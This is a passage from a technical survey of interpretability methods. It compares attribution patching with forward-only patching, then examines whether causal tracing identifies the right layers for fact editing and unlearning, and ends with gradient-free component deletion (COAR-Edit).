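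Attribution patching clearly outperformed every forward-only method, even though Kramár and colleagues had tuned the forward-only methods' settings to minimise the measured compute and attribution patching has no settings to tune. Among the forward-only methods, Blocks, Hierarchical and Subsampling outperformed testing components one at a time in random order. Attribution patching did only slightly worse on the two unrelated passages, so its lead doesn't depend on carefully matched prompts.

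Kramár and colleagues don't put the forward-only methods in a single order. Their advice depends on the components and prompts:

| What the researcher is testing | Recommended method |
|---|---|
| Neurons, many prompt pairs | Attribution patching |
| Parts of attention heads, many prompt pairs | Attribution patching with corrected attention weights |
| Neurons or parts of heads, one prompt pair | Attribution patching with both corrections described below |
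| Layers or groups of layers | Ordinary patching |
| Layers at every position of a long prompt, one pair | Blocks |
| Layers at every position of long prompts, many pairs | Subsampling |

The last three rows apply even when gradients are available. However, Kramár and colleagues didn't test layers, so the advice about layers is based on reasoning. They caution that their results may not hold for much larger models or other architectures.

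### Where attribution patching goes wrong

Saturated attention is one source of error in gradient-based estimates. As one token's score changes, a head's attention weight on it follows an S-shaped curve that is flat at both ends. Suppose the score is 10 points ahead of the other tokens combined, which gives a weight of 0.99995, and patching lowers the score by 12 points. The weight falls to 0.12. But attribution patching extrapolates from the slope at the starting point, which is 0.000045, so it predicts a fall of only about 0.0005 and makes an important component look irrelevant.

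Kramár and colleagues correct this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the model. Doing this for all queries and keys takes less computation than two forward passes. In Pythia-12B, the correction removed many of the false negatives.

Gradient-based estimates can also miss a component whose effects cancel. A component can raise the output measure directly by 1.0 while lowering it by 0.8 through later layers, for a true effect of 0.2. If the gradient overstates the effect through later layers by a quarter, the estimate is zero. To break up the cancellation, one can repeat the backward pass once per layer, ignoring that layer's contribution each time, and average the absolute estimates. This takes many more backward passes. Averaging over many prompt pairs also helps, because exact cancellation tends to occur only on particular prompts.

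These corrections leave much of the error in place. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of it to the way the rest of the network responds to the patch. They write the error as

$$\text{true effect} - \text{estimate} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H \delta$$

where $\delta$ is the change in the component's activation and $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how the slopes themselves change. This curvature was 2 to 66 times as large as the curvature at the component itself, and the two were almost uncorrelated. A correction based only on the component's own activation function made the estimates worse.

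In GPT-2 Small, head 11 in layer 4 helps detect the repeated name in the John and Mary task. It ranked 7th by patching but 27th by attribution patching, which underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4. Adding the second-order term raised it to 12th. In Pythia-410M, however, the same correction increased the average error on the most important components from 22% to 47%, because the patches were too large for a single step. Splitting each patch into five smaller steps reduced the error to 18% but required more backward passes.

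Patching a component directly avoids all of these errors because the model runs with the actual new value. It also works with the KL divergence, where attribution patching fails. Blocks and Subsampling share these advantages, but they add errors from chance and from interactions between components. Even an exact sweep is an imperfect standard because patching components one at a time misses their joint effects, as *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) points out.

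### How large the errors are

Zhang and Wang measured the error on the five most important components for 14 combinations of model and task. The error was between 7% and 69% of the range of true effects. In Llama-3.1-8B, it was about 20% on the John and Mary task and 53% on factual prompts.

The errors can be much smaller for neurons. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) compared attribution patching with a full sweep of the 14,336 neurons in a layer of Google's Gemma-2-9B. The table gives the average time per layer, over three layers and 30 prompts per task. The error is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute true effect.

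| Task | Full sweep | Attribution patching | Error | Attribution patching with 256 direct tests | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| John and Mary | 125 s | 0.29 s | 1.5% | 2.7 s | 1.0% |
| Factual prompts | 53 s | 0.28 s | 1.8% | 1.3 s | 1.2% |
| Subject–verb agreement | 69 s | 0.29 s | 1.4% | 1.6 s | 0.7% |

The sweep took 190 to 430 times as long as attribution patching. It used thousands of times as many passes, but batching probably reduced the difference in running time. These error rates aren't directly comparable with Zhang and Wang's, which cover only the largest effects and include larger components such as attention heads. Patching one neuron is usually a small change, so a linear approximation predicts its effect well.

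The last two columns show how a few direct tests can improve all the estimates. Zhang and colleagues first patched 64 neurons with a wide range of estimates and found the median error. They added this error to the estimate of every neuron they hadn't patched, which works because the errors on a given prompt often have the same sign. They then used the other 192 tests on the neurons with the largest estimates. In a larger run on the John and Mary task, it took 2,416 direct tests to get the error below 1% without the shared correction.

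Direct measurements did much worse as a substitute for gradient estimates than as a correction to them. In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues estimated attention heads' average effects from 1,600 direct measurements alone. The error was 6 to 15 times as large as when they used the same measurements to correct gradient estimates, and it was also larger than the error from uncorrected attribution patching. But they had chosen which heads to measure by the size of their gradient estimates, which left many heads unmeasured. Spreading the measurements evenly, as Subsampling does, might have worked better.

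*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) improves the backward pass by replacing some of the true slopes with rules from an older method for explaining image classifiers. For example, it treats the divisor in each rescaling step as a constant, although the divisor depends on the activations. RelP still takes two forward passes and one backward pass. The table shows how closely estimates from attribution patching (first) and RelP (second) correlated with direct patching on 100 prompts from the John and Mary task.

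| Model | Residual stream | Attention outputs | Feed-forward outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.75, 0.97 | 0.98, 0.96 | 0.20, 0.99 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.74, 0.85 | 0.46, 0.97 | 0.01, 0.96 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.39, 0.77 | 0.94, 0.96 | 0.91, 0.95 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.23, 0.55 | 0.40, 0.57 | 0.47, 0.62 |

Across eight models and three types of component, RelP had a higher correlation than attribution patching in 23 of 24 cases. It was still far from accurate in Qwen2-7B, the largest model. The 2024 comparison that favoured attribution patching used neurons and parts of heads, so it provides little evidence about the large feed-forward and residual-stream activations on which attribution patching did worst here.

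Attribution patching can also fail completely. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) found no significant correlation (0.089) between attribution patching's estimates and the effects of direct patching in π0.5, a model that controls robots. When the change to the instruction involved a direction, attribution patching predicted a large positive effect, but the effect measured by direct patching was negative.

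Poor estimates of patching scores can still rank connections usefully, at least when judged against circuits previously found by hand. When Syed and colleagues scored the connections in the small model that completes Python documentation, attribution scores explained only 27% of the variation in the patching scores. Yet attribution patching recovered the hand-found circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks, with far fewer passes. On the Python task, running ACDC afterwards on the connections that attribution patching had kept improved the results further.

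### Estimating gradients from small perturbations

If a model is differentiable but the software can't run a backward pass, a researcher can estimate the slopes by nudging all the components at once. Let $\delta_i$ be the change that patching would make to component $i$, and let $g_i$ be its attribution score, the effect that the slope predicts. For each sample, the researcher gives every component a random sign $z_i$, either 1 or −1. One pass shifts each component by $\varepsilon z_i \delta_i$, where $\varepsilon$ is a small number such as 0.01, and a second pass shifts each by the opposite amount. If the two outputs are $L_+$ and $L_-$, then

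$$\frac{L_+ - L_-}{2\varepsilon} \approx \sum_j z_j g_j$$

Multiplying by $z_i$ isolates component $i$, because $z_i^2 = 1$:

$$z_i \sum_j z_j g_j = g_i + \sum_{j \neq i} z_i z_j g_j$$

Each product $z_i z_j$ is equally likely to be 1 or −1, so the second term averages zero and the estimate is right on average. Each of the other components adds $g_j^2$ to the variance. After averaging $m$ samples,

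$$\text{variance of the estimate} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j \neq i} g_j^2$$

Suppose a model has a million neurons with effects of 0.001 each. Their squares add up to 1, so the standard error is $1/\sqrt{m}$. Reducing it to 0.02 takes 2,500 samples, or 5,000 passes, which is far fewer than a sweep of all the neurons. This would be enough to detect a neuron with an effect of 0.10, which is five standard errors. But measuring the typical neurons with a standard error of 0.001 would take a million samples, or two million passes, twice as many as the sweep.

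Zhang and colleagues give a formula of the same form for the error in curvature estimates made with random signs, and their measurements fit it closely. In 41 settings on Qwen3-8B, the median ratio of observed to predicted error was 1.003. Their estimates used gradients, so the results support the noise formula but don't test the forward-only version.

Subsampling has the same noise formula but needs only one patched pass per sample, plus the unpatched runs. Small perturbations reduce the bias from interactions between components. But they estimate the slope, so they also bring back the errors from saturated attention and cancelling routes, and they still give zero for the KL divergence. Full-size swaps are therefore usually a better use of forward passes for finding components with large effects.

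In an integer model, small perturbations may have no effect. Suppose a unit's activation is 40 on the clean prompt and 75 on the corrupted one. Moving it 1% of the way toward 75 gives 40.35, which rounds back to 40. If the same happens to every unit, the clean and perturbed passes give identical outputs and every estimate is zero. A change from 40 to 41 can also disappear if the next step divides by 16 and discards the remainder, because both give 2. Patching in 75 gives 4, so the full swap changes the result of the division.

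Larger perturbations can cross these steps, and the evolution strategies that trained EGG show that random changes to an integer model can provide a useful signal. With larger perturbations, however, the method needs many samples and estimates the average slope over a range of values instead of the slope at one point.

### A bound on the components a search missed

After testing the top-ranked components, a researcher can run Subsampling on the rest to put an upper bound on how large their effects could be. Kramár and colleagues developed this check for attribution patching, but it uses only forward passes, so it could follow any search.

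The test starts from the assumption that a component has an effect of at least $\theta$ and asks whether the data rule this out. If $\bar{I}_+$ and $\bar{I}_-$ are the average output changes in runs that patched the component and runs that did not, then

$$t = \frac{\theta - |\bar{I}_+ - \bar{I}_-|}{\sqrt{s_+^2/n_+ + s_-^2/n_-}}$$

where $s_+$ and $s_-$ are the standard deviations of the two sets of runs and $n_+$ and $n_-$ are the numbers of runs. This is Welch's t-test, which allows the two sets to have different variances. A large $t$ means the measured difference is too small to be consistent with an effect of $\theta$.

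The bound is the smallest $\theta$ that the test can reject for every remaining component. It needs no extra correction for testing many components, because if the test can't reject a value of $\theta$ for even one component, the bound must be higher than that value.

For example, suppose 1,000 remaining heads have effects of about 0.02 each, and each run patches 3% of them. After 1,000 runs, each head has been patched about 30 times, and its estimate has a standard error of about 0.02. The largest difference is likely to be about 0.065 by chance, and 99% confidence requires a margin of about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.05. The bound is therefore about 0.11, which rules out a missed head with an effect of 0.30 but not one with an effect of 0.10. This would be a stronger check on Erramilli's 752 discarded heads than testing a few at random.

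When Kramár and colleagues tried this check on Pythia-12B with the top 1,024 components set aside, it found the largest missed component fairly early in one case. In another case, there was no large missed component, and the bound kept falling as they added runs. With many prompt pairs, the check took far fewer passes than testing the 1,024 components.

The test assumes that the estimates are nearly unbiased and that the average changes follow a roughly normal distribution without much skew. Interactions can bias the estimates, and a rare subset with a very large effect can skew the distribution. Kramár and colleagues found that the assumptions usually held, and they suggest resampling the data (a bootstrap) as a more reliable but slower alternative.

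The bound also applies only to each component's individual average effect. Two interchangeable heads can each have zero effect and pass the test, even if removing both would destroy the behaviour. A component that matters on only a few prompts can also pass, because its average effect over all prompts is small.

### Models without usable gradients

The Pythia comparison, the RelP experiments, both studies of attribution error and the main experiments with the regression method COAR used only differentiable models. The EGG experiments tested whether an integer model can learn, not which of its components produce a given behaviour. These works therefore support forward-only localization in non-differentiable models only indirectly, in that patching never uses a gradient.

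Direct patching of single components should also work on such models, but methods that patch groups might not work as well. EGG clips values at 127, for example, so if two units would each raise a value of 40 by 60, either one alone takes it to 100, but both together take it only to 127. Their joint effect is 87, while their separate effects add up to 120. Rounding can also remove two small changes when each is made alone but not when they are made together, which makes the joint effect larger than the sum of the separate ones.

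EGG is small enough to test this directly. A researcher could sweep every unit to measure the true effects, then count how many passes Blocks and Subsampling need to find the largest ones, as Kramár and colleagues did for Pythia. They could also use the sweep to check whether an invented slope works in the backward pass. RelP's results are mildly encouraging because its rules often predicted the effects of patching better than the true gradients did, but those results come only from models that had true gradients.

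## Whether the located component is the right one to edit

Experiments since 2023 have given little support to two inferences that connect locating a fact with editing it, although edits in some places do last better than edits in others. The first is that if restoring a component's clean activation brings a fact back, that component's weights are the ones to change in order to change the fact. Meng and colleagues followed this reasoning when they traced factual recall to the middle feed-forward blocks and then edited those blocks. Many researchers also make the reverse inference and treat a successful edit as proof that they found the right place.

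### How an edit works and how researchers score it

Meng and colleagues' editing method, ROME, changes one matrix, $W$, in one feed-forward block. $W$ maps the activations of the block's neurons, $k$, to the vector $v$ that the block adds to the residual stream. ROME treats $W$ as a lookup table in which, at the last token of the subject, $k$ identifies the subject and $v$ contains the model's stored information about it. The method first uses gradient descent to find a new vector $v^*$ that makes the model give the new answer, then changes $W$ so that the same $k$ produces $v^*$.

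MEMIT, a later method from the same group, edits many facts at once and spreads the change over several layers. For one layer, the change is

$$\Delta = R K^{\top}\left(C + K K^{\top}\right)^{-1}$$

where the columns of $K$ are the activations that identify the edited subjects, and $R$ is the gap between the desired outputs and the current ones. The matrix $C$, estimated from ordinary text, records which patterns of activation the layer uses for everything else, and it keeps the change small for those patterns. This second step is matrix algebra and needs no backward pass, but the search for $v^*$ does.

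A good edit changes the answer, still works when someone rewords the question, and leaves other facts unchanged. The CounterFact dataset can be used to test all three. For each fact, it provides a false answer to insert, several paraphrases, and prompts about similar subjects whose answers should stay the same. For example, an edit that makes the model place Paris outside France should not change where it places Marseille.

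Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, scale each score so that 1 is the best possible result. If $p$ is the probability of the false answer before the edit and $p'$ is its probability afterwards, then

$$\text{rewrite} = \frac{p' - p}{1 - p}, \qquad \text{neighbourhood} = 1 - \frac{|p' - p|}{0.5 + |p - 0.5|}$$

The paraphrase score uses the first formula on reworded prompts, and the neighbourhood score uses the second on prompts about similar subjects. Suppose an edit raises the probability of the false answer from 2% to 95% on the original prompt, and from 2% to 22% on a prompt about a similar subject. The rewrite score is then 0.95 and the neighbourhood score is 0.80.

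### Tracing effects and edit success, fact by fact

Meng and colleagues used tracing results averaged over many facts to choose which layer to edit. Hase and colleagues asked whether the tracing result for an individual fact predicts how well editing that fact will work. They used GPT-J (28 layers, 6 billion parameters) and 652 CounterFact facts that it already completed correctly. They traced each fact by restoring feed-forward blocks five layers at a time and took the largest effect at any token as the layer's tracing effect. They then edited the fact with ROME at each of nine layers.

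At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and rewrite score was −0.13, so edits worked slightly worse on facts that tracing located there. At most other layers, the correlation was close to zero.

Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to predict edit success from the choice of layer, the tracing effect, or both. The table gives the share of variation that each regression explained for ROME.

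| Score | Layer alone | Tracing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewrite | 0.947 | 0.016 | 0.948 |
| Paraphrase | 0.279 | 0.001 | 0.303 |
| Neighbourhood | 0.011 | 0.003 | 0.015 |
| Average of the three | 0.620 | 0.003 | 0.629 |

The first row is less dramatic than it looks, because ROME's average rewrite score was above 96% at every layer except the last. The choice of layer therefore mostly separates the last layer from the rest, which leaves little other variation for tracing to explain. Tracing had more to explain in the paraphrase score, where the choice of layer leaves 72% of the variation unexplained, but it accounted for only 2.4 percentage points of that. Neither layer nor tracing explains much of the variation in damage to similar subjects.

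The result also held for GPT-2 XL, for a second dataset of questions (ZSRE), and for a version of the test that set activations to zero instead of restoring them. Hase and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers, to check whether the result arose because most facts are spread over so many layers that any edit hits part of them. For these facts, adding the tracing effect raised the explained variation from 0.927 to 0.929.

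Tracing didn't save time either. On one GPU, tracing the 652 facts took about twelve hours, while trying one editing method at eight layers took about eight hours.

These experiments compare layers and measure tracing effects over five layers at a time. A finer test, of single heads or neurons, might predict edit success better.

### Why an edit can work in the wrong place

Hase and colleagues' proposed explanation is that one layer can override what others contribute. Suppose layers 5 to 9 each add 2 points to the score for "Spain" over "Sweden", for a total lead of 10. Tracing finds these layers because restoring them brings back part of the lead. But an edit that makes layer 15 add 20 points for "Sweden" changes the answer to "Sweden", even though layer 15 had no part in recalling the fact. An edit at layer 3 can do the same if later layers pass its output on.

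Tracing measures where the old information is, while editing depends on where new information can enter and still reach the output. Hase and colleagues summarise their hypothesis as "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They did not test it, and they note one difficulty for it. Swapping a transformer's layers badly damages the model, so one would expect where information enters to matter more than it seems to.

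They also tried to make editing more like tracing by adding four goals besides inserting a false answer. They tested each goal with four editing methods: ROME, MEMIT, and ordinary fine-tuning of one layer or five. The table shows how much of the variation in rewrite score was explained by the choice of layer across the four methods, and the most that tracing added for any of them.

| Goal of the edit | Layer alone | Largest gain from tracing |
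|---|---|---|
| Insert a false answer | 0.677 to 0.947 | 0.002 |
| Produce the answer the model gives when noise hides the subject | 0.067 to 0.751 | 0.015 |
| Erase the true answer | 0.643 to 0.925 | 0.003 |
| Strengthen the true answer | 0.383 to 0.905 | 0.011 |
| Produce the true answer despite noise on the subject | 0.345 to 0.697 | 0.032 |

The last goal is almost identical to causal tracing, and it is the only one for which Hase and colleagues found a clear positive relationship. Even there, tracing added at most 3.2 points. The erasure row is the most discouraging for practical use, because knowing where a fact is located should most help someone who wants to remove it.

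Causal tracing did help find the right token and the right kind of block. On average, ROME works better at the subject's last token than at other tokens, and editing feed-forward blocks works better than editing attention. Hase and colleagues did not test whether either result holds for individual facts.

### One layer for every fact

If the choice of layer matters more than the fact's own tracing result, one layer might work for all facts. *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (Datta, Liu and Chhabra, 2026) tested this by editing every fact at every layer of GPT-2 XL, LLaMA 2 (7 billion parameters) and Gemma 3 (12 billion). It compared the best layer for each fact with the best single layer for a whole dataset. The single layer usually did almost as well. On CounterFact, for example, its rewrite accuracy was at least 98.7% in all three models, compared with 100% for the best layer for each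 fact.

The largest gaps were on a dataset of biographies. The single layer reached 83% in GPT-2 XL and 85% in Gemma 3, compared with 89% and 93% for the best layer per fact. The layer chosen by causal tracing reached 69% and 68%. Layers chosen on 10% of a dataset did about as well on the rest as the layers that were best there, so a researcher can find a good layer by trying edits on a small sample.

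Tracing was still better than picking layers at random, and its disadvantage was often small. On GPT-2 XL, layers that Datta and colleagues chose with a gradient-based score did only about 2% better overall than layers chosen by tracing. The gradient-based score was 30 to 60 times as fast as trying every layer, whereas tracing sometimes took as long as the trial edits it was supposed to replace. Someone without access to gradients would therefore do better to choose a layer with a few trial edits than with tracing, provided the edits themselves don't need gradients.

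Tracing can also give different layers for the same fact when the prompt is reworded. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location with three wordings and got layers 16, 12 and 20. For the Space Needle, rewording the prompt moved the result from layer 18 to 14. Five prompts are only an illustration, but a spread of eight layers is awkward for a method like ROME, which edits only one layer. Averaged over many facts, tracing supports a claim about a range of layers, but it doesn't show that a particular fact is in a particular layer.

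### Editing the traced site in masked diffusion models

The masked diffusion models that Park and Jo traced provide another test, because they have the same early feed-forward site as ordinary language models but generate text differently. They adapted MEMIT to these models by adding one mask to the prompt for each token of the new answer. The masks had to be present while they fitted the edit, because later tokens can change the subject's activations in these models.

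They edited 500 CounterFact facts in one batch and counted an edit as successful if the generated text contained the new answer. LLaDA gave the new answer for 91% of the original prompts and 56% of the paraphrases, while Dream did so for 97% and 51%. Before the edit, both models gave the new answers at most 1% of the time.

These edits used layers 4 to 7 in both models, which Park and Jo chose by trying every window of four layers rather than by tracing. In LLaDA, tracing would have led to a similar choice, since its ranking of the layers had a correlation of 0.98 with the ranking by edit success. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33. The tracing effect faded after the early to middle layers, but edits kept working well beyond them, as Hase and colleagues' explanation predicts.

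The correlation for LLaDA is consistent with the near-zero correlations in GPT-J, because Park and Jo compared layers after averaging over facts, while Hase and colleagues compared facts within a layer. Neighbouring windows also share most of their layers, which makes both curves smooth and a high correlation easier to get.

The best token to edit also wasn't always the one where tracing found the strongest effect. In DiffuGPT-m, a diffusion model with 355 million parameters, the feed-forward effect was strongest at the first token of the subject, but edits there succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 91% at the last token.

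Editing the right place was not enough when the new answer was longer than one token. Most CounterFact answers are a single token, so Park and Jo built another test set with 200 facts for each answer length. The table shows how often the edits succeeded.

| Model | 1 token | 2 tokens | 3 tokens | 4 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3 | 98% | 95% | 92% | 89% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 100% | 99% | 97% | 95% |
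| LLaDA | 92% | 60% | 33% | 27% |
| Dream | 97% | 88% | 47% | 34% |

The two diffusion models, LLaDA and Dream, failed on most of the longer answers. While filling in an answer, they pass through states in which only some of its tokens are masked, but Park and Jo had fitted the edit only with every token masked. They tested LLaDA edits that worked in the fully masked state by revealing one correct token, and the model got at least one of the remaining tokens wrong in 33 to 53% of cases.

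They then edited the same layers but also fitted the edits on partly revealed answers. Success on four-token answers rose from 27% to 73% in LLaDA and from 34% to 80% in Dream. Extra optimization explains only a small part of the gain, because LLaDA reached 39% when they used the larger number of steps but kept every token masked. A researcher who saw only the original failures might have blamed the choice of layers, when the problem was how the edits had been fitted.

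### Whether a successful edit confirms the location

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, tested the converse inference, from successful editing to localization, on attention heads. They used Alpaca-7B, a fine-tuned LLaMA model with 1,024 heads, and TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that people often get wrong because of common misconceptions. Following an earlier method called inference-time intervention, they trained a simple classifier on each head's activations to tell true answers from false ones. They then selected the 16 heads with the most accurate classifiers, rather than locating heads by patching.

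The original method steers each of these heads with a fixed vector, computed from the head's average activations on true and false answers. Wang and Veitch compared the selected heads with 16 random sets of the same size. They scored the answers on truthfulness multiplied by informativeness, since a model can avoid falsehoods by saying nothing useful. Editing the selected heads produced far better scores (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), and editing random heads often had no noticeable effect. By the usual standards, this is good evidence that truthfulness depends on the selected heads.

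Wang and Veitch suspected that the fixed vectors were poor edits and that better ones would change the comparison, so they trained the edits with gradients, using pairs of true and false answers to make the true ones more likely. With these edits, the 16 selected heads worked about as well as training the output projections of every layer. But random sets of heads often worked just as well, including sets that had looked useless before.

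Sixteen heads might give an edit so much freedom that the choice of heads no longer matters, so Wang and Veitch trained edits on 24 randomly chosen single heads. Five worked as well as training the output projections of every layer, and none of the five had an accurate classifier. If the sample is representative, roughly 70 to 430 of the model's 1,024 heads would work equally well, so a successful edit to one of them can't show that truthfulness is located there.

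The trained edits are less local than the phrase "single head" suggests. If $o$ holds the outputs of all the heads in a layer and $W$ is the layer's output projection, the edit adds

$$(a^{\top} o)\, W b$$

to the residual stream. Wang and Veitch allowed $b$ to be non-zero only for the chosen heads, which limits what the edit can write. They put no such limit on $a$, which sets the strength of the edit from the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer. An edit "at" a random head could therefore use information from a head that does distinguish true answers from false ones. A version that also restricted $a$ would be a fairer test of single heads.

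The selected heads kept a slight advantage when the model assigned probabilities to given answers instead of writing its own. They may carry information about truth without controlling what the model writes. Monitoring them would then be unreliable, because changing unrelated heads can alter the model's answers.

The same caution applies to the head that Darm and colleagues found by steering. Adding a vector there can change the model's judgements about spacecraft requirements, but the model may normally make those judgements elsewhere. A useful control is to optimize edits at random heads with the same effort. Ablation is less prone to this problem because removing a head's output gives a researcher much less freedom to write new information into the model.

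### Editing where the model looks up the fact

Most of these experiments count an edit as successful if the model's answers change. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (Guo, Syed and colleagues, 2024) argues that location matters more for whether the edit removes the old knowledge than for whether it changes the answers. The paper divides recall into two stages. Earlier feed-forward blocks look up facts about the subject and add them to the residual stream, and later components extract the relevant fact and turn it into an answer. An edit to the later stage can block one route to the answer but leave the fact in the model, where another kind of question can still elicit it.

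They use "output tracing" for methods that rank components only by their effect on the output. They compared two such methods, causal tracing and attribution patching, with a search for the lookup stage in Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. For facts about which sport an athlete plays, they trained simple classifiers to read the sport from the activations after each layer. Accuracy rose sharply over layers 2 to 7 in Gemma-7B and 2 to 8 in the other two models, so they took the feed-forward blocks in those layers as the lookup stage.

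Classifiers would not work for CounterFact because its answers don't fall into a few categories. Guo and colleagues instead used path patching twice, first to find the components that affect the answer directly, then to find the feed-forward blocks with the largest effect through those components.

| Step | Needs gradients through the model? |
|---|---|
| Causal tracing | No |
| Attribution patching | Yes |
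| Classifiers on saved activations | No |
| Path patching | No |
| Fine-tuning the chosen components | Yes |

Forward passes alone are therefore enough to locate the lookup stage, and the only gradient-based localization method in the comparison was among those that did worse. However, all the edits required gradients.

Every method did almost perfectly on the prompts used for the edit. The methods differed when Guo and colleagues edited the model to associate 16 or 64 athletes with a false sport and then asked multiple-choice questions about them. Edits at the lookup blocks produced the new answer over 40 percentage points more often than edits at components found by the other methods.

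They also tested whether the old facts could come back, by retraining the edited models on the true sports of half the athletes and then asking about the other half. Models edited at the components that causal tracing located recovered up to 63% of the old answers, compared with about 20% for models edited at the lookup blocks. Guessing among three sports would be right a third of the time, so the 20% may not reflect any recovery.

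In another test, they tried to make the models forget the sport of every basketball player. The table gives accuracy on the forgotten facts, the facts to be kept, and the forgotten facts in multiple-choice form. The last column gives the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| What they trained | Forgotten facts | Kept facts | Multiple choice | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Components from attribution patching | 0.000 | 1.000 | 0.767 | 0.602 |
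| Components from causal tracing | 0.201 | 0.998 | 0.849 | 0.611 |
| Lookup blocks | 0.002 | 0.995 | 0.110 | 0.613 |
| Random components | 0.952 | 0.980 | 0.822 | 0.612 |
| All feed-forward blocks | 0.000 | 0.994 | 0.279 | 0.606 |
| The whole model | 0.000 | 0.985 | 0.196 | 0.595 |

Output tracing clearly did worse than the lookup blocks here, and it also did worse than no localization at all. Training the whole model lowered multiple-choice accuracy to 19.6%, already below the 25% expected from guessing among four sports. Training the lookup blocks lowered it further, to 11.0%, and gave slightly better scores on kept facts and general knowledge. In the retraining test, training the whole model or random components was also competitive with training the lookup blocks. The lookup blocks' clearest advantage over unlocalized training is in the multiple-choice test on individual athletes.

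Guo and colleagues also used classifiers to read the athletes' sports from the edited models' activations. After edits based on output tracing, the classifiers could still recover the original sport almost perfectly in some early layers, but they recovered it much less often after edits at the lookup blocks. Part of this difference is automatic, because changing a late layer can't affect the activations before it. The difference still matters in practice, because any later component that can read a fact left in the early layers can use it.

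The results fit with those of Hase and colleagues better than they first appear to, because both found that a component's effect on the output is a poor guide to where to edit. Guo and colleagues add that locating components by what the model computes before the answer can work better. Causal tracing might also do better if researchers looked only at the subject's last token, where Meng and colleagues found the early site. In one CounterFact test, the components that Guo and colleagues chose by causal tracing contained 36% of the lookup stage's parameters, compared with 9% for attribution patching.

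The lookup result is again precise only to a range of layers. The edits covered six or seven whole feed-forward blocks for the sports facts, and Guo and colleagues left out attention heads that also seemed to influence the early representation of the sport.

### Planting knowledge in known weights

The researchers in these experiments did not know for certain where a fact was. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, solved this by choosing the location in advance. They further trained two language models, with 1 and 7 billion parameters, on personal details of 1,200 invented people, divided into six groups. Text about a group could update only the random 5% of weights assigned to that group, while ordinary text could update all the weights.

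They then used three existing methods to remove the model's information about people from three of the groups, and checked which weights each method changed. Their score is the probability that a weight from the right set shows more sign of being targeted than one outside it, so 0.5 is chance. For email addresses in the smaller model, the best existing method scored 0.515. A comparison method that could change only the right weights scored 0.915.

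Knowing the location made removed email addresses harder to recover. Boglioni and colleagues retrained the models on other people's details and then prompted them repeatedly for the removed addresses. Models edited with the method that was given the location of the right weights leaked the fewest, although that method used a simpler learning rule than its competitors. But for phone and driving licence numbers, the best existing method was just as resistant to recovery.

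The near-chance scores are weak evidence about whether these methods can find the right layer or head. Boglioni and colleagues scattered the planted weights at random, so every large component contains about the same share of them and none is more correct than another. The compared editing method that builds on causal tracing also reused earlier conclusions about early to middle layers instead of running a new trace. The experiment does show that a method can suppress an answer very well while changing mostly the wrong weights. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, likewise conclude from controlled experiments that locating and changing particular parameters does not dependably remove knowledge.

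Single neurons are the least tested case, since none of these studies compares editing neurons found by patching with editing random ones. Boglioni and colleagues cite earlier evidence that attribution methods pick out largely the same neurons for different memorised texts. Editing such a neuron would probably affect much more than one fact.

### When the edit itself uses no gradients

Nearly all of these edits relied on gradients, either to find the new vector or to train the weights. The exception is the fixed-vector edit that Wang and Veitch tried first, which needs only average activations from forward passes. Location mattered most for this edit, which worked well at the selected heads and usually did nothing at random ones. Gradient training can find edits that change the behaviour from many places, but averaging activations does not adjust the vector to make up for a poor location.

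A researcher without gradients may therefore have more reason to care about location than these studies suggest. The evidence is one comparison on one model, and Wang and Veitch point out a weakness in it. They used the same activations to select the heads and to determine the vectors they added, so heads that carried little information about truth would also have received noisier vectors.

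## Making and checking an edit with forward passes alone

The simplest gradient-free edit is to delete the located components permanently. Deletion also avoids the mismatch between tracing a fact and rewriting it, because an ablation search measures the effect of the same change the edit makes.

### Deleting components

Shah and colleagues built an editing method, COAR-Edit, on COAR, their regression on random ablations. The researcher picks target examples, on which the output should change, and reference examples, on which it should stay the same. The method then has three steps:

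1. Run COAR on every target and reference example to get a score for each component on each example. A negative score means that deleting the component should raise the right answer's lead.
2. Compare each component's scores on the two sets with a t-statistic:

$$\tau = \frac{\mu_T - \mu_R}{\sqrt{\sigma_T^2/n_T + \sigma_R^2/n_R}}$$

3. Delete the $k$ components with the most negative $\tau$ to improve the model on the target examples, or the $k$ with the most positive $\tau$ to make it worse on them.

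Here $\mu_T$ and $\sigma_T^2$ are the mean and variance of the component's scores over the $n_T$ target examples, and $\mu_R$, $\sigma_R^2$ and $n_R$ are the corresponding values for the reference examples. Suppose a filter averages −0.50 on ten target images, with a standard deviation of 0.40, and 0.05 on ten reference images, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The difference is −0.55 and its standard error is 0.14, so $\tau$ is −3.9. A filter that averages −0.50 on both sets has a $\tau$ of zero. Deleting it would help on the target images too, but would have just as large an effect on the reference images.

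The size of $\tau$ depends on how consistent a difference is as well as how large it is. A filter whose averages differ by only 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.02 in both sets, has a $\tau$ of magnitude 5.6 and ranks above the first filter, although its effect is an eleventh as large. The researcher therefore has to check that the chosen deletions are strong enough, and can set $k$ by testing several values on separate examples.

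Shah and colleagues tried the method on image classifiers. The accuracies in the table are for the images that each edit targeted.

| Goal | Components deleted | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forget the class "chain-link fence" | 8 of 22,720 | 66% | 20% |
| Ignore a planted trigger | 25 of 2,306 | 37% | 84% |
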